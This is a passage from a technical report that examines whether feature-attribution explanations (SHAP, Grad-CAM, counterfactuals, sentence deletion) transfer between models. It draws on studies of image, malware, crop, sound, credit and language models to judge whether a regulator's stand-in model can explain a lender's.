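Results are more encouraging if the explanation from one model only has to be useful on another. In the DFKI experiment from 2023, *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, the researchers used one image network to select the important parts of each picture, removed the rest, and showed the result to other networks. One selecting network was EfficientNet-B7, which has a convolutional design. The other was a vision transformer, which works very differently. The networks that received the pictures, EfficientNet-B6 and B5, are close relatives of B7. Their accuracy was:

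| What the network saw | EfficientNet-B6 | EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Parts selected by B7, soundness saliency | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| Parts selected by the transformer, soundness saliency | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| Parts selected by B7, Grad-CAM | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Parts selected by the transformer, Grad-CAM | 44.2% | 43.5% |

Soundness saliency looks for parts of a picture that are enough to preserve the network's answer. With this method, it made little difference which network selected the parts. With Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, accuracy fell by about 20 points when B7 selected the parts and by more than 30 when the transformer did. The explanation method therefore mattered more than the architecture. But the experiment didn't compare these parts with parts of the same size chosen at random or taken from the centre of each picture. This matters because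 any decent network will recognise a dog if the mask leaves most of it visible, whatever features the network normally uses.

The best counterexample to pessimism is a study of credit decisions. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019) trained a small neural network on 1,000 German loan applications. Their method explains a decision with a counterfactual, an altered version of the applicant that would get the opposite decision. The network rejected a 27-year-old woman who had been in her job for less than a year and wanted to buy a new car. It would have approved her if she had been in the job for four to seven years and wanted a used car.

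The network's counterfactuals were then tested on a random forest trained on the same applications, using only applicants about whom the two models agreed. Over 100 repetitions, 86.1% of the counterfactuals also reversed the forest's decision, and 95.2% of applicants had at least one that did. If these results hold for other lenders, a refused applicant could get useful advice from a model that isn't the lender's. The result is more impressive because the search stops as soon as the network changes its decision, so the altered applicant often only just passes, and a slightly stricter forest would still refuse her.

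But this test is much easier to pass than a test of rank agreement. The earlier models *f* = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and *g* = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ rank the two features in opposite orders. Suppose both approve only applicants with positive scores. An applicant at −0.5 on both features scores −0.5 in each model, so both reject her.

| Change to the applicant | Score in *f* | Score in *g* | Who approves her |
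|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both features by 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Both models |
| Raise only *x*₁ by 0.6 | 0.04 | −0.44 | Only *f* |

A counterfactual that changes both features works on both models, despite their opposite rankings. Moore and colleagues allowed up to 5, 7 or 10 changes at once, so any of several changes could have reversed the forest's decision. Their search also uses the Adam optimiser, which tends to move all the selected features at a similar speed, even if the network relies on some much more than others. They don't report how often random changes of the same size would reverse the forest's decision, so it is unclear how much of the 86.1% depends on the explanation.

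The paper's own comparison with SHAP shows how far apart the two kinds of explanation can be. In over 93% of cases, a counterfactual changed at least one feature to which SHAP gave no importance in the same network. (Some of these zeros may come from the SHAP software, which can drop features with small effects.)

The difference matters most when a counterfactual includes a sensitive feature. For every woman the network refused, Moore and colleagues could find a counterfactual that changed her sex to male, and they concluded that the network was biased. Suppose the forest also approves one of these altered applicants. The counterfactual might also have made her four years older and given her a longer work history and a house. Any of these changes could have led to the approval, so an auditor could not conclude that the forest uses sex. To find out, the auditor would have to change only the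 applicant's sex and run the forest again.

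## How far rankings agree when data or features differ

The regulator doesn't have the lender's training records, so her stand-in model learns from different applicants, probably from different years, and her file may lack some of the lender's columns. The strongest early evidence for transfer comes from two models that likewise had no training records in common and shared only some of their features. This is surprising because models often disagree even when they share all their training data, and one would expect different records and features to increase the disagreement.

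### Near-perfect agreement on malware

Rosenberg and colleagues compared two classifiers that decide whether a Windows program is malicious. The target was a gradient boosting model and the stand-in a neural network. Both learned from EMBER, a public dataset introduced by Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*. In the version they used, 2,381 features describe each program, including its byte counts, text strings and imported functions. They ranked the features in each model with SHAP and compared the rankings under three conditions:

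| What the models shared | Tau | Weighted tau | Target accuracy | Stand-in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records and features | 0.989 | 0.997 | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Features only | 0.889 | 0.981 | 97.2% | 90.8% |
| Some features, no records | 0.682 | 0.934 | 96.8% | 88.9% |

Random rankings had a plain tau of about zero throughout. When the two models shared no records, their tau was 0.889, which means they put 94% of feature pairs in the same order. Yet their accuracies imply that they labeled between 6% and 12% of the test programs differently.

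These figures are far higher than those from other studies, which is a reason to examine them. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models on 47 features to predict whether a shipment went by air. When they retrained their tree models on new random splits of the data, the average rho between SHAP rankings from the same type of model was only 0.76 to 0.79. It would be surprising if a neural network's and a tree model's rankings of 2,381 features matched much more closely than one tree model's rankings of 47 features did after retraining.

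The many unimportant features may explain part of this. Rosenberg's target has 100 trees with 31 leaves each, so it makes at most 3,000 splits, and boosted trees tend to split on the same strong features repeatedly. It probably left many features unused, whereas a neural network usually gives every feature some weight. If the target used only half the features and the network used all of them, tau could not exceed 0.87 under the paper's formula. Since tau was 0.989, it seems that either many features had exactly zero importance in both rankings or the software put tied features in the same order.

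Either would inflate tau. Suppose two models agree about which 238 features matter but order those 238 at random. If the software lists the other 2,143 in column order for both models, tau is 0.99. Weighted tau would be about 0.93, so the reported 0.997 shows that the models agreed more closely than that near the top. But with so many features, weighted tau could still be 0.997 if the models ordered the first 18 at random and agreed perfectly on the rest. An auditor rarely reads past the first 18, and Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how many of the leading features matched.

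In Balfaqih and Arief's freight models, the full rankings agreed much more closely than the top-five sets did. Rankings from different models, averaged over 20 training runs, had a rho between 0.83 and 0.98 because most features barely mattered in any of the models. The average Jaccard similarity of their top-five sets was only 0.44, which corresponds to about three features in common, and one pair of models shared only one.

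The malware experiment also tests only a mild difference in data. Rosenberg and colleagues split the records at random into two halves, so both halves contained the same families of malware from the same period. They used only one split, so the effect of a different split is unknown. A regulator whose records come from another lender's customers faces a harder problem because the data differ more.

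The paper also reports results for integrated gradients and two related methods, with taus of 0.80 to 0.83 for different records and 0.64 to 0.66 for different features. It doesn't explain how these gradient-based rankings were obtained for a tree model. This problem doesn't affect the SHAP results.

In the condition with different features, each model received a random half of the full set. Two such halves should have about 25% of the full set in common, but the paper reports 32%, which is practically impossible by chance. The figure may be a share of the features that at least one model used, which would come to about 33%. The paper also doesn't explain how it ranked features that only one model had. Presumably it left them out. If it had given them zero importance, tau would have been about 0.08 even for models that agreed perfectly about the shared features, assuming that every feature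 a model received had some importance.

### What a missing feature does

When a model lacks a feature, related features take over its work. Suppose the lender's score is

$$y = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

where both features are in standard deviations from their means and have a correlation of 0.95. The regulator's records don't include $x_1$. The best estimate of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $0.95x_2$, so her model becomes

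$$\hat{y} = (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.95)\,x_2 = 0.955x_2$$

The lender's model gives $x_2$ a ninth of the weight it gives $x_1$, while hers uses only $x_2$. Her scores still have a correlation of 0.96 with the lender's, so she could not tell from her model's good predictions that the two models weight the features so differently.

A weaker correlation has a smaller effect, but it can still change the ranking. Suppose the lender's model also uses an unrelated feature $x_3$, with a weight of 0.5, and the regulator also has data on this feature.

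| Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Weight of $x_2$ in the lender's model | Weight of $x_2$ in the regulator's model | Weight of $x_3$ in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.955 | 0.50 |

When the correlation is 0.5 or more, the two models rank $x_2$ and $x_3$ in opposite orders, so their rankings disagree even if we compare only the shared features. This may be why Rosenberg's tau fell from 0.889 to 0.682 when the models had different features.

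If $x_1$ is an applicant's savings and $x_2$ is the default rate in the applicant's postcode area, the regulator would wrongly accuse the lender of relying on postcode when its model mostly uses savings. She could just as easily make the opposite mistake if she has savings data and the lender doesn't, because postcode may look unimportant in her model and dominate the lender's. She should therefore ask for the lender's list of inputs, even if it won't disclose anything else. She can then drop the columns that the lender doesn't use. She can't add the ones she lacks, but she can remove similar columns from her own model to see how far postcode moves in the ranking.

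Under conditional SHAP, as the BMI example showed, extra columns can change the results even if the model never uses them. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) calculate in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that when each feature in a group of *m* determines all the others, each gets 1/*m* of the credit, even if the model uses only one. So if a lender's data has five equivalent measures of debt and a regulator's has one, the lender would report a fifth as much importance for each measure as the regulator would for its one. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur also added redundant features to EMBER while keeping the detectors fixed, and credit moved away from the features the detectors used at close to the predicted rate.

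They also prove that a change in the population can reverse the sign of the attribution given to a feature the model never uses. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and its average score is 680. In the regulator's records, people with city-centre postcodes average 660, and conditional SHAP gives such a postcode half the difference, or −10. If the lender's own city-centre customers are well paid and average 700, the lender's report on the same model will give the postcode +10.

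### New years and new populations

The best test of how well explanations hold up over time comes from agriculture. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, used maize trials from many places over several years. They described each place and year by 16 conditions, such as heat and available water. They then explained yields through main effects, which relate the conditions to average yield, and interactions, which relate them to how strongly yield depends on a plant's genes. In credit scoring, a main effect would be whether postcode lowers scores on average, and an interaction would be whether it lowers them more for some applicants than for others.

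For each year from 2019 to 2023, the researchers compared an explanation built from the preceding five years of data with one built from that year's data. Each explanation is a list of 16 numbers. A regression gives each number its direction, and SHAP values from an XGBoost model adjust its size. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Before analysing 2024, the researchers fixed their methods and forecast a similarity of 0.831 for the main effects, with an 80% interval of 0.755 to 0.942.

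| Measure | Main effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Median cosine, 2019–2023 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Range of cosines, 2019–2023 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
| Cosine, 2024 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Spearman's rho, 2024 | 0.39 | −0.70 |
| Top-five features in common, 2024 | 3 | 0 |

The forecast for the main effects was correct, and 14 of the 16 conditions had the expected direction. A forecast fixed in advance is much better evidence than a pattern found afterwards. But the order of the conditions transferred poorly, with a rho of 0.39, which a random ranking of 16 features would match or beat about 7% of the time. Cosine similarity can be high even when rankings disagree. For example, the lists (5, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 5) are in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.92. In the maize study, it was mainly the direction of the effects that transferred. This gives an auditor some support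 for reporting that a feature lowers scores, but not for reporting that it is the most important feature.

Poor measurement does not fully explain why the interactions transferred badly. The researchers estimated the genetic effect separately from two random halves of the plants at each place and correlated the results. The two estimates correlated at only 0.35 in 2019, when the interactions transferred well (0.82), but at 0.80 in 2020, when they hardly transferred (0.01). Resampling the data from a single period also gave similar interactions, with cosines of 0.77 to 0.95. A regulator who resampled her own records would likewise find a stable explanation without learning whether it held for another year. Some of the reordering in 2024 may still be noise, because the researchers had only 22 places from which to estimate 16 effects.

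Random splits would have hidden much of the disagreement. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi divided places and years at random instead of chronologically, the median cosine for interactions rose from 0.30 to 0.51, while the main effects hardly changed. This matters for the malware result, which relied on a random split. But agreement was high for grain moisture, a second outcome they examined, with a median cosine of 0.91 for main effects and 0.86 for interactions.

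A change of population can be more disruptive than a change of year. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, Zhang and Yao (2026) predicted how calming or energising people find a sound from 122 acoustic measurements. Models trained on one music collection predicted ratings for another fairly well, with an average rho of 0.59 between predicted and actual ratings. When models were transferred between music and environmental sounds, such as traffic or birdsong, the average rho was 0.05.

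They then selected important measurements in four ways and counted how many described variation over time, as opposed to the level of sound at different frequencies:

| How they selected measurements | Selected | Describing variation over time |
|---|---|---|
| Significant SHAP importance within one kind of sound | 12 | 2 |
| Same direction of effect in music and environmental sounds | 8 | 5 |
| Importance in a simple additive model | 10 | 6 |
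| Important in all of ten near-optimal models | 6 | 4 |

SHAP, the standard choice, mostly selected sound levels, the measurements whose effects reversed between music and environmental sounds. It described the models accurately, since they did use sound levels to predict ratings within their own collections, but its ranking did not show that these effects would reverse elsewhere. The counts are small, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

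Another experiment in the paper shows that the direction of a feature's effect can transfer even when predictions don't. The researchers smoothed 80 recordings so that their tone changed more slowly, and ran them through a model trained on music and one trained on environmental sounds. Both models rated the smoothed recordings as calmer in about 70% of cases. Premise 1 clearly fails for these two models, yet an auditor who inferred the direction of this effect in one model from the other model would have been right, though she could only have known that by running both.

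### Stable rankings that teach an auditor little

Rankings can also agree for reasons unrelated to the target. Zhang and Yao trained three models on the same data and found that the models' top-20 lists shared 4 measurements, whereas three random lists drawn from 122 measurements would share about 0.5. But when the researchers shuffled the ratings among the recordings and retrained the models, the lists still shared 3.75 on average, even though the models predicted the shuffled ratings no better than chance. Presumably the models picked up the same accidental patterns or favoured the same kinds of measurement. Rosenberg and colleagues compared their models only with random rankings, so their study can't rule out some agreement of this kind. A regulator could shuffle the defaults in her records, train two models on the shuffled records, and require her real models to agree clearly more than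 these do.

In *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning*, Dehghan and Ashrafi (2026) trained a linear model on data from 886 medical students in Lausanne to predict a combined score for burnout and depression. The model's seven features ranked in the same order in all five groups of students they tested, including one from other faculties, with anxiety first and satisfaction with health second. They report a Kendall's tau of 1.0 for these top two features. With two features, tau only records which one ranks higher, a limit that *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) also notes for rank correlation. The matching order of all seven features is stronger evidence of stability.

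But this stability was almost guaranteed, because the researchers applied one model with fixed weights to every group. Anxiety was about ten times as important as health satisfaction, so the groups would have had to differ enormously to reverse that order. To test transfer, the researchers would have had to train a new model on each group.

Dehghan and Ashrafi trace the importance of anxiety to the questionnaires. The depression questionnaire was part of the outcome, and its scores correlated at 0.72 with the anxiety scores. They replaced each student's anxiety score with the part that depression did not predict and retrained the model. Anxiety fell from first to sixth, and the share of variation the model explained fell from 41% to 16%. When they instead removed the link with depression from the burnout scores, the model explained under 2%. They call the original ranking largely an artefact,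 but accept that anxiety and depression often occur together, so the adjustment also removes part of a real relationship.

The ranking is correct about the model, which relies on anxiety, and misleading only about what causes burnout. This distinction matters to an auditor because her finding is about a model, but overlap between features and outcome can mislead her too. Suppose the lender's and the regulator's records both include the number of payment reminders sent to each borrower. Reminders are nearly the same thing as missed payments, so almost any model would rank them first. The agreement would be real and would transfer to most other lenders, but it would not be evidence about postcode. She should remove such features before measuring agreement, or report agreement on postcode separately.

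Stability under resampling is also easy to overestimate. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the same feature ranked first in 96 of 100 models of credit-card default, while features in the middle of the list changed rank. The top features were less stable in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), which used an ensemble of models on the Framingham heart data. The two blood-pressure measurements ranked first and second in one model but near the bottom in some others.

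Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, help explain when rankings are stable. They trained models on 100 random 80% samples of each of three student datasets. To compare types of model, they correlated a linear model's weights with a random forest's built-in importance scores. They also tested whether the linear model could predict results for unseen schools, courses or cohorts.

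| Dataset | Students | Rho, linear model and forest | Variation explained, random split | Variation explained, unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open University | 32,593 | 0.75 | 47% | 41% |
| Portuguese schools | 649 | 0.50 | 24% | below zero |
| Higher education | 145 | 0.29 | 4% | far below zero |

A value below zero means the model predicted worse than a simple average. Agreement was highest in the largest dataset, but the importance measure changed along with the model, as in the study of software defects. Random selections also overstate stability, because any two share about 80% of their records.

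In the Portuguese data, a student's past failures had the largest average weight in the linear model, and the sign never changed in 100 selections. Yet the same type of model, trained on one school, was useless for the other. It could have failed because grades at the second school were lower across the board, even if past failures mattered just as much there. Training a separate model on each school and comparing the two rankings would test this, but Ma and Zhang did not do so. A regulator with records from several lenders can run the same test by training one model per lender and checking whether postcode ranks similarly in each.

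## Whether open language models can explain closed ones

Most of the classifiers compared so far take a table of features as input. A lender could also have a language model read the written parts of an application, such as a letter explaining missed payments. Many of the most capable language models are closed, so customers can send them text but can't inspect them. Anyone can download an open model such as Qwen or Llama and study it in full. An auditor may therefore hope to explain an open model and apply the explanation to a closed one.

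Two studies have tested whether open language models can explain closed ones, and their results seem to conflict. One found that language models often give the same answer for different reasons. The other reports that a cheap model's explanations are over 90% as good as an expensive model's own.

### How deleting a sentence gives an attribution

A language model continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It becomes a classifier if the prompt asks a question and allows only a few answers, such as "true" and "false". Its score is then the log-odds, the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities:

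$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x)$$

Suppose the lender's model is given an applicant's file and the statement "This applicant will repay". It assigns a probability of 0.30 to "true" and 0.60 to "false", so the log-odds are −0.69. The auditor deletes the sentence that names the applicant's neighbourhood and runs the model again. The two probabilities swap, and the log-odds rise to +0.69. The sentence's attribution is the original log-odds minus the new log-odds, or about −1.39, which means the sentence counted against the applicant. Repeating this for every sentence in a 20-sentence file takes 21 queries, including the one on the full file.

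Log-odds also give the auditor a glimpse of the model's internals. Just before it produces a token, the model has turned the prompt into a list of numbers, $z$, and it holds another fixed list, $u_t$, for each token $t$. The token's log-probability is the dot product $z \cdot u_t$ minus a constant that is the same for every token. A customer of a closed model can't calculate this constant, but it cancels when she subtracts one log-probability from another:

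$$\ell(x) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}})$$

An attribution therefore measures how far deleting a sentence moves $z$ in the direction that separates "true" from "false".

### Eleven models and four levels of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta compared four Qwen 2.5 models, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which make 55 pairs. They call the open model in a pair a surrogate, but in this report's terms it is an independent model. Their main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 true/false questions, each about a short passage. They deleted each sentence in turn, including the instructions and the question, which gave up to 27,516 attributions per model.

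They measure agreement at four levels:

| Level | What the measure compares | Access it needs | Median r² on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | Log-probabilities from both models | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Change in log-odds after a deletion | Log-probabilities from both models | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic | How far a deletion moves $z$ | Internals of both models | 0.843 |
| | How closely that movement lines up with the true/false direction | Internals of both models | 0.201 |
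| | Average attention to each sentence | Internals of both models | 0.904 |
| Cross-level | The stand-in's average attention with the target's attributions | Internals of the stand-in, log-probabilities from the target | 0.002 |

For pairs of an open and a closed model, the medians were 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions. The overall figure for attributions, 0.451, is well above the noise floor of 0.175 and far below the ceiling of at least 0.913. One model's attributions explain a little less than half of the variation in another's, and random variation between runs accounts for very little of the rest. The median was only slightly higher when the stand-in came from the target's own family (0.489) than when it came from a different one (0.439).

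Predictions also agreed better than attributions on the other benchmarks. On WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two options fills a blank, the medians were 0.224 and 0.152. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, they were 0.791 and 0.334. On the three rounds of ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, they were 0.44 to 0.53 and 0.27 to 0.31. (RACE and ANLI have more than two possible answers and use a relative of r², so their values aren't comparable with those from BoolQ.)

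Agreement fell to 0.168 when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences. Random variation can't explain the drop, because agreement fell just as far, from 0.399 to 0.165, among the five open models whose outputs never vary between runs. This is a problem for the regulator, because a postcode or a neighbourhood's name is only a word or two in an applicant's file. A stand-in might correctly identify the sentence that mattered but be a poor guide to which word in that sentence mattered.

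Agreement was lower still when the researchers changed the instructions. They gave every model ten alternative sets of instructions for 400 ANLI questions and compared how the log-odds shifted. The shifts had a mean r² of 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose predictions agreed at 0.84, had an r² of 0.095 for the shifts. An auditor who tries a reworded instruction on another model therefore learns very little about how a lender's model would respond to it.

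### Same answer, same confidence

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 exaggerates the difference between predictions and attributions. The r² for predictions, pooled over all the questions, is high partly because the models tend to give true answers higher log-odds than false ones. Suppose two models' log-odds average +5 for true answers and −5 for false ones, with independent random variation in each model (a standard deviation of 2). Among true answers alone, or false answers alone, the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated. But with equal numbers of true and false answers, the pooled r² is (25/29)², or 0.74.

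Attributions get no such boost, because each is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, and anything that raises both equally cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each answer:

| BoolQ questions | Predictions | Attributions | Pairs (of 55) in which predictions agree better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
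| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| Answer is true and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| Answer is false and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

The gap nearly disappears within each answer and reverses when both models are right. Keeping only questions that both models get right removes every case in which either one leans the wrong way. This narrows the range of the log-odds, which by itself lowers r², so the reversal doesn't show that models agree more about reasons than about answers. The researchers present this comparison as a diagnostic to read alongside the pooled results.

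Attribution agreement changes much less from row to row, staying between 0.43 and 0.56. An auditor needs this figure and should report it instead of inferring it from how well the predictions match. Prediction agreement is still useful for choosing between stand-ins, because pairs with a higher pooled r² for predictions almost always had a higher one for attributions too, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs.

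### Attention agrees best and explains least

Attention weights control how much each part of a text affects a language model's processing of the other parts. Researchers have often treated them as explanations, and an auditor can read them directly from an open model. But a stand-in model's attention weights explain practically none of the variation in another model's attributions, although attention weights are very similar across models. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose predictions and attributions matched no other model's, distributed its attention much as the larger ones did.

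The figure of 0.002 is a slightly unfair measure of attention, because attention can't be negative, while a sentence can count for or against an answer. When the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, average attention explained 20% of the variation in their size, or about 14% for sentences of the passage alone. Attention therefore gives a weak indication of how much a sentence matters and almost no indication of whether it counts for or against the answer. Like the output of an insensitive explainer, attention can match across models without showing what any one of them relies on.

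Much of the agreement about how far a deletion moves $z$ is also uninformative, because deleting an instruction disturbs every model more than deleting a sentence of the passage does. The r² was still 0.681 after shuffling the values among segments with the same role and position. On passage sentences alone, it was 0.599 before shuffling and 0.046 after, so some of the agreement does reflect content. On those sentences, the movement in the stand-in also explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, much more than any other internal signal tested.

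### When Qwen names GPT-4o's main reason

Knowing which sentence mattered most may be enough for an auditor, even without the full set of attributions. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether Qwen 2.5-14B could stand in for GPT-4o in finding that sentence. They ranked the questions by the attribution of the passage sentence that most strongly favoured Qwen's own answer. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest.

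The auditor can calculate support without any access to the target, so she can tell in advance which explanations are more likely to carry over. The pattern also held for the other commercial models and for a smaller stand-in:

| Target | Qwen 14B, high support | Qwen 14B, other questions | Llama 8B, high support | Llama 8B, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 47% | 79% | 42% |
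| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 43% | 70% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83% | 46% | 81% | 43% |

On Qwen's high-support questions, random guessing would match GPT-4o 29% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question, which requires no model, would match it 63% of the time. Qwen, the stand-in, matches it 82% of the time, 19 percentage points more than comparing words.

The stand-in's confidence cannot replace support as a predictor of whether the top sentences will match. For the third of questions where Qwen's log-odds were largest in magnitude, its top sentence matched the target's 57% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest (medians over six targets). A model can be confident in an answer without relying on any one sentence.

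One limit that matters for credit is that the stand-in answered "true" to between 82% and 86% of the high-support questions. For "false" answers, Qwen matched its targets on only 53% to 68% of high-support questions, compared with 44% to 52% of the others. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences can't show the effect of missing information. The same problem would arise if a lender's model refused an applicant because her file contained no proof of income.

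Second, the stand-in is least helpful when the target makes a mistake that the stand-in avoids. In those cases, the top sentence matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even on high-support questions, compared with 66% to 80% when both models gave the same wrong answer. An auditor looking for errors in the lender's model would need a stand-in that makes the same errors.

### Screening a stand-in before use

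The more optimistic study, *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, ACL 2026), proposes saving money by explaining a small, cheap model in place of an expensive one, after checking that it is a suitable stand-in. LIME typically runs a model on about 1,000 altered copies of each input, so explaining GPT-4o's outputs on 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries and can cost over $100.

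Fidelity measures the quality of an explanation by how well it predicts the target model's answers. LIME and SHAP each fit a simple formula to a model's outputs, and fidelity is the share of altered copies of an input for which that formula gives the same answer as the target. A formula fitted to the stand-in model has to come close to the fidelity of one fitted to the target itself.

The screening has two stages. The first tests the stand-in once for the whole task, using a sample of inputs on which both models give the same answer. For each input, the researchers calculate

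$$d = q_{\text{stand-in}} - 0.9\,q_{\text{target}}$$

where the two $q$'s are the fidelities of the stand-in's explanation and of the target's own, both in predicting the target's answers. If the target's own explanation predicts 90% of its answers, the stand-in's has to predict at least 81%. After each new input, they compute a 99% confidence interval for the average of $d$. The stand-in passes if the whole interval is above zero and fails if it is all below zero or if 50 inputs don't settle the matter.

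In the second stage, the auditor checks whether the two models give the same answer for each input she wants to explain. If they do, she uses the stand-in's explanation. If they don't, she computes an explanation of the target itself.

Across three tasks and two explanation methods, 98.9% of the stand-ins that passed the first stage met the 90% standard. This is reassuring because checking the interval after every input gives an unsuitable stand-in many chances to pass by luck. The screen also rejected some suitable models, about a fifth of them under LIME. Passing depends on an average over inputs, so the explanation for any one applicant could still be poor.

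The first stage also requires access to the target, because it uses the target's outputs for as many as 50,000 altered inputs, so the regulator with the postcode finding can't run it. It suits an auditor who can make a limited number of queries and has thousands of decisions to explain.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the explanations were useful for shortening prompts. Prompts often include worked examples for the model to imitate, but longer prompts cost more. The researchers removed the examples that Qwen's explanations ranked as least important, while keeping GPT-4o at 90% or more of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 55% of the examples this way, compared with 60% using GPT-4o's own explanations. The paper reports this as 92% of the best achievable result. However, they could remove 46% by choosing examples at random, so Qwen's explanations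 closed about two-thirds of the gap between random removal and GPT-4o's own explanations.

In the other test, they added harmful examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative attribution. On film reviews, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the stand-in's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% with random deletion. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the figures were 90.7%, 91.5% and 79.6%. An example that misleads one model presumably misleads others too, which makes this task easier for a stand-in than ranking ordinary sentences.

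### Why the two results are compatible

A fidelity above 90% and an r² of 0.45 can both be right, because fidelity depends only on which answer the target gives. Suppose a file has two important sentences, A and B. The target's log-odds start at −1.5 and rise by 3 if A is present and by 2 if B is present. The stand-in's log-odds rise by 2 for A and by 3 for B.

| Sentences left in the file | Target's log-odds | Stand-in's log-odds | Answer from both |
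|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +3.5 | +3.5 | True |
| Only A | +1.5 | +0.5 | True |
| Only B | +0.5 | +1.5 | True |
| Neither | −1.5 | −1.5 | False |

An accurate explanation of the stand-in predicts all four of the target's answers, so its fidelity is 100%. But B is the main reason in that explanation, while the target relies more on A. The attributions that Chlenski and colleagues compare would show this difference, because deleting A lowers the target's log-odds by 3 and the stand-in's by 2.

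A stand-in's explanations also work better when researchers discard inputs on which the models disagree. On high-school chemistry questions, explanations of Qwen 7B predicted 58.6% of GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs overall, and 73.4% when Liu and colleagues kept only questions on which the models agreed. But this filter is probably not the main reason the studies differ, since the Meta researchers' median r² for attributions rose only from 0.451 to 0.586 when they kept just the questions that both models answered correctly.

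Fidelity can also be high if the target gives most altered inputs the same answer. The results for Qwen 0.5B, the smallest stand-in, suggest that this happened with film reviews. Its LIME explanations predicted 98.8% of its own answers but only 12.7% of GPT-4o mini's. Most likely, Qwen 0.5B gave nearly every altered review the same label and GPT-4o mini usually gave the other one. If so, always guessing that other label would predict 87.3% of GPT-4o mini's answers, compared with 86.9% for explanations of Qwen 7B, a much better model.

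The same guess would be right about GPT-4o only 73.6% of the time, whereas Qwen 7B's explanations reached 89.3%, so they did contain information about GPT-4o. These figures are for all reviews, including those on which the models disagreed. An auditor who uses the screening should require the stand-in to beat the best constant guess as well as the 90% threshold.

Which of the two measures an auditor needs depends on what she wants to know. High fidelity is the right evidence for predicting whether the lender's model would still refuse an applicant after parts of the applicant's file were removed. To report that the neighbourhood was the main reason for the refusal, the auditor needs agreement between attributions, which fidelity does not establish.

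### Which closed models still provide log-probabilities

Measuring agreement between attributions in this way requires log-probabilities from the target model, and the newest closed models provide fewer of them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to stop requesting log-probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning (the working-out it does before it answers). They can do this in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide.

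Chlenski and colleagues left out the GPT-5 family and Claude for lack of log-probabilities, but users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, obtained some from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Requests for two or more alternative tokens often failed. An auditor who gets only the probability $p$ of the chosen answer can estimate the log-odds as $\log(p/(1-p))$ if she assumes that the rest of the probability belongs to the other answer.

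With reasoning off, however, she may not be auditing the model as the lender uses it. A model that reasons about a file before answering could weigh the sentences differently than it would if it answered immediately. Neither study tested this kind of reasoning, and both used models from the time of GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

Even APIs that provide log-probabilities limit how many they return. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a request returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If a model is almost certain of "true", "false" may not be among them, and the auditor can't compute the log-odds. In the Meta study, this problem removed about a quarter of the deletions for pairs that included GPT-4.1, and those were the deletions where a model was most confident.

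Closed models can also change without notice. Gemini returned identical results in five repeat runs, but the attributions from those runs correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the earlier attributions was 0.891, lower than the 0.953 between its repeat runs. An auditor should therefore collect the target's outputs at about the time of the decisions she is investigating, and repeat any screening if the supplier updates the model.

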